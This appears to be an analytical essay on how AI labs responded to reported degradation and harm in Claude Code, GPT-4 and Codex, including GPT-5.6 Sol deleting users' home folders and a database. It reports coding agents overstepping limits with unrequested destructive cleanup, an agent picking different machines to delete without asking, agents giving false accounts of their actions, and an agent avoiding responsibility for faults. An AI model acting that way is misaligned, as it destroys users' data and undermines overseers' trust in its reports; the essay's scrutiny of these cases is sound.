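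The largest open question is why the decline started so early. Claude's ratio of reads to edits fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and ended at 1.6. About three quarters of the total fall came before the first of Anthropic's three changes. InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms align closely with those changes, which is fair for the kinds of symptoms reported but not for their timing.

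Adaptive thinking may account for some of the early decline. A few hours after Cherny's first reply, another user sent in five conversations in which Claude had invented details such as a software version. Cherny found that every request had used high effort. The turns with invented details contained no reasoning, while those with extensive reasoning were correct. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. The user did so and still got poor results, although another user reported a large improvement. Anthropic's post-mortem does not discuss adaptive thinking.

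The comparison between periods also has problems. Opus 4.6 arrived partway through the good period, so most of the baseline probably comes from an older model. Vanik's earlier January logs had been lost, and the percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 in the bad one. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March, which could have affected the March figures but does not explain the drop in mid-February.

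Some of the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude's attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility for a fault, and the script caught 173 after 8 March and none before. But Vanik wrote it in response to these problems, so it may have caught none earlier only because it was not yet running.

Laurenzo was right about the effect and at least partly wrong about the cause. A report can easily combine the two, because people who notice a fault usually look for an explanation. A user can see from their logs that Claude reads fewer files than before, but can learn much less from them about what Anthropic changed. If a lab shows that the user's explanation is wrong, what the user observed still needs to be explained.

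Cherny partly recognised this by offering other causes. The effort default was a real cause and seemed to account for many of the complaints, but a known cause can divert attention from an unknown one. When Cherny replied, around 6 April, the reasoning bug had been active for about eleven days, and it continued for several more.

Changing the default effort level could not explain all the complaints, because some came from users it could not have affected. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set effort to its maximum and still found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive. The five conversations that Cherny examined had also used high effort.

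### False alarms in the same dispute

Anthropic had reason to be cautious, because some of the public evidence was wrong. On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place on its hallucination benchmark, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks common to both, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference appeared to come from a single answer (VentureBeat covered both posts). The benchmark therefore did not show that Opus 4.6 had become worse, though the model may have been performing worse in Claude Code at the time.

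Some of the complaints may also have arisen without any change in the product. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raised the possibility that people get used to a tool that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws. This could produce complaints about any popular model, and OpenAI had investigated a similar wave of them about its Codex agent in 2025. But it would not make Claude read fewer files before an edit, so measurements of the agent's actions can help distinguish a change in the product from a change in users' expectations, provided that the work has stayed similar.

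### What Anthropic told its users

Some customers felt that Anthropic had "gaslit" them by denying a problem that it later admitted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, writes that the company's early communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It told Nolan that the faults had specific technical causes, that it had documented these in full, and that it had shipped the fixes.

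Anthropic announced the change to the effort setting on the day it shipped, so Cherny could reasonably answer "This is false" to the claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code. Its statements about the other faults were less satisfactory. On 11 April, the day after the fix for the reasoning bug, the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims about quality. When Axios asked about the complaints for an article published on 16 April, Anthropic referred it to a 6 March post about effort settings. Anthropic publicly explained the bug a week after the article.

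None of this proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It had confirmed the bug only recently and may have wanted to finish its investigation first. But it could have told users earlier that it was investigating and did not yet know the cause. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, argues that developers value a status update or a notice in the product during an incident more than a detailed explanation weeks later. With an earlier notice, users could have raised the effort setting or started new sessions after a break, and stopped looking for the fault in their own prompts.

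Many users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. The company denied this but acknowledged to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. All three changes reduced, or were meant to reduce, the amount of text Claude produced or processed, which helps explain why the suspicion persisted. Anthropic said it made the changes to shorten waits, use less of customers' allowances and make answers less wordy. Those aims overlap with saving computing power, and the published evidence does not establish how much each one mattered.

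Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in introducing any change that might reduce intelligence. It also said that users had made the fixes possible by sending feedback from inside the product or posting specific, reproducible examples. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) likewise concluded that the complaints reflected real problems and that the models had not caused them.

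Users soon disputed whether the repair was complete. According to InfoQ, one wrote on Reddit that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April. Others objected that Claude Code was passing more tasks than they expected to Haiku, a cheaper model. Anthropic had not addressed this in its post-mortem.

Bugs that affected saved reasoning continued to appear. *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (Classmethod, 2026) lists 39 bug fixes in a September release, eight of which concerned the loss of cached prompts or reasoning. The count does not show how many users these bugs affected or whether they made the code worse. But it suggests that Anthropic needs a test specifically for reasoning lost during long or interrupted sessions, since its general evaluations missed the fault in March.

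## Complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and Codex in 2025

Anthropic's users were right that Claude Code had become worse. OpenAI faced similar complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 and its coding agent, Codex, in 2025, but had better grounds than Anthropic for doubting them. Both OpenAI disputes were about lost quality, not harmful conduct.

### OpenAI's denial in July 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By about May, some regular users were convinced it had got worse, and by July they were calling it "lazier" and "dumber". One popular theory was that OpenAI had weakened the model to cut computing costs.

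On 13 July Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president for product, replied on X that the company had not made GPT-4 dumber and that each new version was smarter than the last. His "current hypothesis" was that people who use a model more heavily start to notice problems they had missed. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI executive says the company hasn't 'made GPT-4 dumber'* (2023), he also asked users for examples of tasks on which the model had regressed and promised to investigate them.

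Welinder's hypothesis was reasonable, because people often try a new model on easy tasks first and then move on to harder ones, so they see more failures even if the model stays the same. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off. But a lab can give this answer to any complaint about decline, including a correct one, so the hypothesis needs a test. Welinder didn't offer one, though OpenAI still had the March version and could have shown users unlabelled answers to their own prompts from both versions. If only their expectations had changed, users would have had no reason to prefer the March answers.

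OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 to developers on 13 June and scheduled an automatic upgrade on 27 June for every application that had not specified an older version. A developer whose program started misbehaving in July could therefore have been using a different model without knowing it. The June release cannot have caused the complaints made in May, although ChatGPT may have received other updates.

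### What changed between the March and June versions

A few days after Welinder's denial, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the two versions by putting identical questions to both through OpenAI's API. In its most widely repeated result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. An October revision added further tests, and the two editions together show more mixed results.

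| Test of GPT-4 | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers correctly identified as prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct answers on a balanced set of primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs accepted exactly as the model wrote them | 52% | 10% |
| Programs accepted after removal of text that was not code | 52% | 70% |
| Correct counts of "happy numbers" when told to reason in steps | 83.6% | 35.2% |
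| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Correct answers from an agent searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the first edition's test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites.

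Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version that it was composite. In a transcript from March, the model listed the divisors it needed to try, then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's default guess had changed but that it had not lost an ability.

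The balanced test in the revised paper partly supports them. If the scores on primes stayed the same, the March version classified about 70% of the composites correctly and the June version nearly all of them. The June version's overall score of 51.1% is close to the 50% that a model would get by always answering "composite". The March version did better, but many of the composites were easy because Chen and colleagues had drawn them at random. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so a model could classify close to 70% of them correctly by looking only at the last digit.

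Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, meaning what it does with the prompt it receives. Models acquire most of their capabilities during pre-training, which takes months and is not repeated for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper, and labs do it regularly to change how a model responds. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a model's behaviour to change between versions while its capabilities stay largely the same.

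The coding results fit this explanation well. The June version was worse than the March version at following the prompt's instruction to return only code. It put formatting marks around its programs, and the automatic judge rejected the programs. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the March version had.

The "happy numbers" test is harder to explain away. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, and GPT-4 had to count such numbers. Telling the model to reason step by step raised the March version's accuracy by 56.6 percentage points, but the June version's by only 3.2. Narayanan and Kapoor had also noticed that the June version often skipped the steps, but thought this unimportant for primes because the March version only appeared to do the calculation. In the happy-number test, the steps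 seem to have improved the March version's answers. A different prompt might have restored the ability, but users whose prompts had worked in March would have got wrong answers in June.

Some of the drops look worse than they were. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them. This could break a program that expects lower-case letters, though a person reading the answer might not notice.

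On 20 July, a week after Welinder's post, OpenAI updated its developer announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The company wrote that most of its metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and that its evaluation methods were not perfect. After feedback from customers, it also kept the March version available until at least June 2024, nine months longer than planned. The update did not strictly contradict Welinder, because a new version can be better on average and worse for a particular customer. But his flat denial had not mentioned that possibility, which mattered most to people whose work had stopped functioning.

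The study did not support every complaint either. It tested versions offered to developers, while many complaints came from people using ChatGPT, and some complaints predated the June version. It also provided no evidence that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not suggest this. Zou told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

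### The "laziness" complaints of late 2023

In November 2023 users began to report that GPT-4 was shortening its answers or telling them to do the work themselves. On 8 December OpenAI's ChatGPT account acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", and this time the company did not suggest that users were imagining it. OpenAI (2023) wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix.

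The fact that the model had not changed since 11 November was weak evidence against the complaints, because the version released by that date could already have been lazy. OpenAI seems to have recognised this. In a follow-up post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, it said that only some prompts might be affected and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice. It added that training was "not a clean industrial process", and that two training runs on the same data could produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal habits.

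Users meanwhile suggested that GPT-4 was doing less work because it had learned from its training text that people work less in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer answers when the prompt gave the month as May. Others had trouble reproducing the result, and Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small enough to be chance. The laziness could still have been real even though this theory failed.

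A better way to study the complaint was to turn it into a test. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes such a test by the makers of Aider, a coding tool that works with several companies' models. They chose 89 programming tasks that tended to provoke lazy answers, and GPT-4 Turbo left placeholder comments such as "add logic here" in 12 of them. Asking for the edits in a different format made the same model about three times less lazy. GPT-4 Turbo could evidently do much of the work it had been skipping, so a test of its best performance could have missed the problem.

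OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January 2024, about two months after publicly acknowledging users' complaints. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) said the model was intended to reduce cases of "laziness" in which the previous one did not finish a task. In early February Altman announced that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had accepted the users' observation, but neither announcement gave a cause.

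### How OpenAI investigated Codex

Codex consists of a model that runs on OpenAI's servers and an app, editor extension or command-line program that runs on the user's computer. On 15 September 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding. It later told developers that it would update the model regularly (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). Over the following weeks, more and more users complained that Codex was performing worse.

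In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one developer wrote that the web version had been outstanding until mid-September but that about two thirds of tasks now hung or failed. Others described slow work, careless mistakes or trouble with usage limits. A later poster said Codex worked extremely well and asked the others which interface and model they were using and exactly how it failed. Those details mattered because the complaints could easily have had several unrelated causes.

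OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of a decline in its own use of Codex or in its main product metrics, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the question full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) presented their findings on 31 October, one week after OpenAI announced the plan. Tibo wrote that the team did not understand the problem well enough to dismiss it.

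The engineers first made individual complaints traceable. A new version of the feedback command let users classify and describe a problem, and OpenAI could then trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used. Anthropic promised to do this more widely after its own investigation the following spring. OpenAI's engineers removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off, and planned to remove 80 more. Each flag is another way two users' systems can differ, so removing flags left fewer combinations to check.

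A dedicated group then spent five days proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. As part of this work, the team built statistical models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details such as their software version, operating system, subscription and the hardware that served them. If users on one type of hardware were leaving more often, that could point to a fault even if none of them had described it.

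This analysis and direct tests both pointed to slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI withdrew from service. A second problem was compaction, which Codex uses when a session nearly fills the amount of text the model can handle. Codex asks the model to summarise the session and continues from the summary. It could then end up summarising earlier summaries, and OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. More sessions were using compaction over time, so users could see a decline even if the model had not changed. OpenAI reduced the repeated summarising and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

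Another bug was in the code that restricts which words or symbols the model may choose next, so that its output fits a required format. It pushed the model into unfamiliar sequences of text, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file when it could not apply an edit. This usually gave the right result, but could cause trouble if something interrupted Codex after the deletion.

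Several suspected causes turned out to be harmless. The engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the programming interface that connects Codex to the model and found only two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. They also tested web search and two months of prompt changes, and found no decline. When they tested every command-line version from 0.40 onwards, they found that one update had reduced token use by about 10% with no loss of performance.

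Tibo concluded that OpenAI had "not found a conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline. The report instead attributed the complaints to a combination of changes in behaviour and smaller faults. Users had also begun to connect Codex to more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests led it to recommend simpler setups. Some complaints were therefore correct even though the search had found no general fault. OpenAI created a standing team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

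### The slowdown that the investigation missed

The investigation missed a fault that had been in the command-line program since 1 October. The fault greatly slowed some commands that Codex ran on users' computers. On 8 January 2026 a user, John Zachary Fitch, sent OpenAI a report that identified the cause and included a way to reproduce the slowdown.

Programs often rely on shared libraries, which are files of ready-made code for jobs such as fast matrix calculations. On some computers, a setting called an environment variable tells programs where to find these libraries. Version 0.43 of the Codex command-line program added a security measure that deleted several such variables at startup, so any program Codex then launched ran without them. That program might use a slower library, or do calculations on the main processor instead of the graphics processor. It would usually still give the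 right answer, without an error message.

In Fitch's matrix-calculation test in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the task took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a slowdown of about 11 times. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for some work on graphics processors, but gives no individual timings for those. In its notes for the release that contained the fix, OpenAI confirmed that the missing variables had caused "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked Fitch for the detailed investigation.

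The fault affected only some setups, including certain scientific Python installations, computing clusters and machines with libraries in unusual places, and only when the work depended on those libraries. Neither Fitch nor OpenAI has published how many users were affected. Most ordinary web development would not have triggered the fault, but a researcher training a model on a graphics processor could have lost hours.

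Fitch attributes the miss to timing. The security measure ran before the main program started, when OpenAI's logging and performance tools could not yet record anything. It was also absent from the debug builds that developers use to find faults. In December an OpenAI engineer had fixed a crash in the same start-up code, but could reproduce it only in a release build (OpenAI, 2025). The crash was easy to notice because it stopped the program, whereas missing variables only made some work slower.

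Although the timing explains why nobody saw the code running, it doesn't explain why nobody noticed its effects, since OpenAI had moved its employees to the public version and its tests covered versions from before and after the fault. Those tests could have caught the fault only if somebody had run a task that used the affected libraries, on a computer that needed the deleted variables, and compared how long it took across versions. Tibo reports task performance and token use for the version tests, and neither would necessarily change if a calculation gave the right answer more slowly.

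The other methods had similar gaps. OpenAI's analysis of delays covered its own servers, but these slow commands ran on customers' machines. Removing feature flags would not have helped, because every release build contained the security measure. The statistical models included the Codex version but, judging by the report's list, not the user's library settings. If one user in 200 had a vulnerable setup and a tenth of those users gave up on Codex, overall retention would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

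OpenAI's team may have seen a symptom of the fault. Users had complained that tasks took too long, and in a few of these users' sessions the team saw Codex retry a task with longer and longer time limits. Tibo attributed this to GPT-5-Codex being very persistent. Fitch lists timeouts among the effects of the missing variables, and a command that runs ten times slower is more likely to exceed its time limit. Nobody has published a check of whether the sessions OpenAI examined had the fault.

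### What OpenAI's search could rule out

Fitch's discovery does not overturn OpenAI's main conclusion, and the complaints probably did have more than one cause. The fault first shipped on 1 October, so it cannot explain a decline that began in mid-September. Slow library calls also would not make a model ignore a design or write careless code. Fitch writes that OpenAI investigated for weeks and found no root cause, but the dedicated group worked for five days and fixed or identified several faults.

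OpenAI had tested the model on different hardware, compared software versions and reviewed changes to its prompts and interface. At least one of those checks would probably have detected a fault that made Codex's answers much worse for most customers. The clean results were therefore good evidence against a large, general decline, but almost no evidence against a slowdown on unusual computers, because none of the published checks was suited to detecting one.

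A support engineer could easily have misapplied the October report. Suppose a customer had written in November that a calculation took a quarter of a second in an ordinary terminal and almost three seconds when Codex ran it. The finding that Codex had no large general fault would have been irrelevant, because the customer had run the same calculation on the same machine with and without Codex, and OpenAI's investigation included no comparable test. The engineer could have found the difference in minutes by asking the customer to print the environment variables in both places.

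OpenAI made such gaps easier to find in 2025 by publishing what it had checked. Welinder's denial in 2023 included a guess about users' psychology, but no list of tests that they could compare with their own experience. The Codex report described the tests in enough detail for outsiders to see that they focused on the model and OpenAI's servers. It would have been more useful if it had also listed the kinds of computer and work that the team had not tested, because users with those setups would have known that their reports were still needed.

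Fitch's report was also much easier to act on than a complaint that Codex felt slow. Fitch connected the fault to a particular code change and a cluster of earlier reports, and gave OpenAI a short test to confirm it. An engineer cited Fitch's report and one earlier report of the same problem in the description of OpenAI's *fix*. The engineer said OpenAI had added the security measure as a precaution, not in response to a known threat, so removing it from the command-line program carried little risk. OpenAI merged the fix on 9 January 2026, one day after Fitch's report and 100 days after the fault had shipped.

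## Reports of deleted files from GPT-5.6 in July 2026

In July 2026, Codex users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, had deleted home folders and a production database without being asked. Such losses are much harder to undo than the slowdown that Fitch found in Codex, which wasted users' time but still let their calculations finish. The new reports concerned harmful conduct rather than lost quality, and a handful of them were enough to get an explanation from OpenAI within days.

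### What three developers documented

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three incidents on 15 July. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on a Mac. Shumer's screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and their contents without moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, in which Codex runs commands directly on the user's computer.

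Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, said the model had emptied a live database. In his screenshot, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together. Some clear the database first, which is harmless only if the database is a test copy. Lemos was also using full-access mode, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

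The third developer, Joey Kudish, said Sol finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup Kudish had not requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a helper that carries out part of the work, and the subagent started deleting files from Kudish's home folder. Kudish recovered the files from backups.

The screenshots are good evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence of why, because they rely partly on the model's own account and agents sometimes misreport what they have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent gave a false account in 11% of the incidents where its reaction was known. When Ticong wrote, nobody had confirmed a common cause, and OpenAI had not answered questions from Gizmodo, which had reported two of the cases.

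Repeated press coverage made the evidence look more extensive than it was. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry called *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, but its text is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and adds no independent case.

### Earlier losses of the same kind

Coding agents had been deleting the wrong files for at least two years. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, including 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. The harm was confirmed in 158 of the reports. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. The products have different numbers of users, so the counts cannot show which is more dangerous.

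Many of these accidents came from tiny errors. In a case quoted by Willison (2025), Claude Code ran a command to delete three project folders but added `~/`, the shorthand for the user's home folder, to the end. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes how a misplaced backslash in a script from an earlier OpenAI model erased a Reddit user's whole drive.

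In March 2026, several people in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* reported that GPT-5.4 had deleted large amounts of data. One had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project, and it deleted about 700 GB from across the drive. OpenAI therefore had public warnings about this kind of accident four months before the July reports.

### What OpenAI had measured before release

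OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, also includes a test for destructive actions. The model must complete a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes and data, which the test deliberately places where the model is likely to damage them.

| Model (higher scores are better) | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
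| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI described Sol as "strong at avoiding data overwrites" and said its score was slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are the share of tasks passed, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two fifths. The newsletter thezvi called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". For earlier models, OpenAI had added instructions to be cautious to the prompt, both in the test and in the product. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so their removal may explain part of the drop in score.

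The test is a poor guide to the July incidents because it covers damage to a user's changes during a task. A model could do well on it and still delete a home folder while cleaning up afterwards.

OpenAI's other evidence was closer to what users later reported. It replayed coding sessions by its own staff, as it had done with ChatGPT conversations, but this time it used simulated tools and ran both GPT-5.5 and Sol. An automated monitor graded the results for misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff.

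One of those real cases closely resembles the later complaints. A user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, ended their active processes and forcibly removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost, and stopped only after the user objected.

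OpenAI disclosed all this prominently. The system card's introduction states that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". OpenAI advised people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long sessions. It also warned that the results mainly indicated risk inside the company, since customers use the model differently.

The July reports were therefore consistent with the internal evaluation. OpenAI knew that Sol overstepped more often than its predecessor and had seen it destroy data outside its instructions. It released the model while describing such cases as rare. The new information in the reports was that customers were now losing whole home folders, a more severe outcome than any in the three incidents OpenAI had described.

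### OpenAI's explanation of 16 July

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote on X on 16 July that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to Sottiaux, the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode without a sandbox or auto-review, an automatic check that rejects high-risk actions. The model would try to redefine the variable `$HOME` as a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake.

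`$HOME` normally points to the user's home folder, where programs look for personal settings. An agent can point it to an empty temporary folder to run a program without touching the user's files, then delete that folder afterwards. But if the change applied only to an earlier command, a later command to delete `$HOME` will target the real home folder.

This could explain Shumer's loss, and perhaps Kudish's, although Kudish described a bad path passed to a subagent. It cannot explain the loss of Lemos's database, which the model cleared by running tests, according to its own output. Full access may have made all three losses possible, but at least two different errors caused them.

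Sottiaux's claim also became stronger as others repeated it. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed "most commonly" to "almost always". On 20 July, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that "not a single reported deletion" had occurred behind Codex's sandbox or its approval prompts. If that was true of the July reports, it was partly because a working sandbox stops an agent from deleting a home folder outside it, without making the model's commands any more careful.

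### What the choice of mode explains

Many commenters blamed the users. One commenter on Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) wrote that full access is off by default and auto-review is on by default, so Shumer must have changed both settings. This criticism has some merit. OpenAI offered a safer mode and advised supervision, and a developer who gives an agent access to a live database without a backup risks losing data to any bad command.

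The opposing view is that a tool should not make such deletions in any mode its maker offers. Full access lets the agent reach every file, but users who turn it on are not asking it to delete their home folder. Sottiaux agreed, writing that OpenAI did not want such deletions "even when a user operates the model in full-access mode". A poster in the forum thread had argued earlier that deleting files is an ordinary part of a coding agent's work, so its maker can predict that some deletions will go wrong and should design for them.

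The safer modes also push people towards full access. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes block legitimate work, such as running tests or using a graphics processor, and that repeated requests to leave the sandbox lead users to switch it off. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a user who approved them by hand. One of OpenAI's later fixes stopped Codex from entering full access unintentionally, so some people may not have chosen that mode.

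A deletion can be correctly attributed to the user's settings even when the model is also at fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in full-access mode GPT-5.5 deletes one home folder per million cleanup tasks and Sol deletes ten, and that neither deletes any inside a sandbox. Every deletion would then depend on full access, which lets a bad command reach the user's files. But nine of Sol's ten would not have happened with GPT-5.5 in the same mode, because it would have issued fewer bad commands.

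OpenAI's simulation supports this explanation, because Sol committed serious misconduct more often even though both models began from the same starting points. The simulation counted several kinds of misconduct together, so its results don't show how much more often Sol deleted files. OpenAI could measure that directly by giving both models the same cleanup tasks with full access to disposable computers.

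Work by Zhong and colleagues also suggests that an agent can have broad freedom without being able to destroy files permanently. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and lets the agent undo its own mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The system runs on Linux and does not protect remote databases, so it would not have saved Lemos's data.

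### How many reports were enough

A single well-documented report can establish that a fault exists, but not how often it occurs. Drug regulators sometimes open an inquiry on the basis of one such report. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions occurred "extremely rarely", and a Slashdot commenter objected that most victims never post about their losses. Both could be right. If only one victim in 100 posted, three public reports would mean about 300 victims, which could still be a tiny share of all Codex sessions.

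Even if the rate was very low, much of the damage may have been permanent. If the 40% in Zhong and colleagues' sample applied here, four in ten victims would have permanently lost some or all of the deleted files. The true share may be lower, since people are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they quickly repaired.

A lab also needs fewer reports to justify a precaution that causes little disruption. Hardly anyone wants an agent to delete their entire home folder, so one credible report was enough to justify blocking that action or requiring confirmation. Withdrawing Sol from Codex would have disrupted far more work, and three reports with uncertain causes were a weaker basis for it. OpenAI could also have restricted full access temporarily while it investigated.

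### The fixes and later reports

On 16 July, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was updating the developer message, the standing instructions Codex gives the model. OpenAI was also guiding more users towards safer modes and adding safeguards to the software around the model. The new instructions partly reversed OpenAI's decision not to use extra cautious prompting for GPT-5.6.

Improving the model itself took longer. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 6 August but left the July version in Codex. The safety results it published with the update did not include the destructive-actions test.

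By 20 August, news outlets had reported a fuller set of repairs. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI had told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on deletion commands and added safety training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, adds that deletion commands now verify their target first. Neither outlet gives the rate of deletions before and after the repairs, which would be the best evidence of whether they worked.

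Meanwhile, Codex had deleted another home folder in a different way, after a Windows user asked it on 4 August to inspect records of earlier sessions. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex mistakenly ran one of the records as a program. The record contained OpenAI's safety instructions, which included `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of a command the model must never run, and the computer executed that command. An instruction not to redefine `$HOME` would not have prevented this. OpenAI's public issue for the bug was still open when Vaughan wrote on 18 August.

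The problem also affected other models, including one from outside OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a Claude model deleted a developer's home folder during such a test. In the GitHub complaint *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger said that Codex, running the newer GPT-6 Sol, had destroyed containers and core system software after being told to reboot a server. This single account is unconfirmed and does not show that the home-folder bug returned, but OpenAI would need to check the new model's actions before blaming the user's settings.

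## Red-team findings and the explanations labs gave for them

OpenAI accepted that Codex had deleted users' files, but there was disagreement about how much the model was to blame. Labs face similar disputes over the findings of red-teamers and other testers. A lab may respond, for example, that the tester used an old version or that the model had treated the situation as a simulation. Such explanations may be true, and the lab can often test them. The cases below all concern harmful behavior rather than a decline in quality.

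### Copilot Designer, 2023 and 2024

In December 2023, Microsoft software engineering manager Shane Jones was testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. He told Microsoft that the tool produced violent and sexualised images, and that he had found a way around the guardrails of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. CNBC later reported that Microsoft acknowledged his concerns, kept the product available and referred him to OpenAI. When Jones published an open letter to OpenAI, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down.

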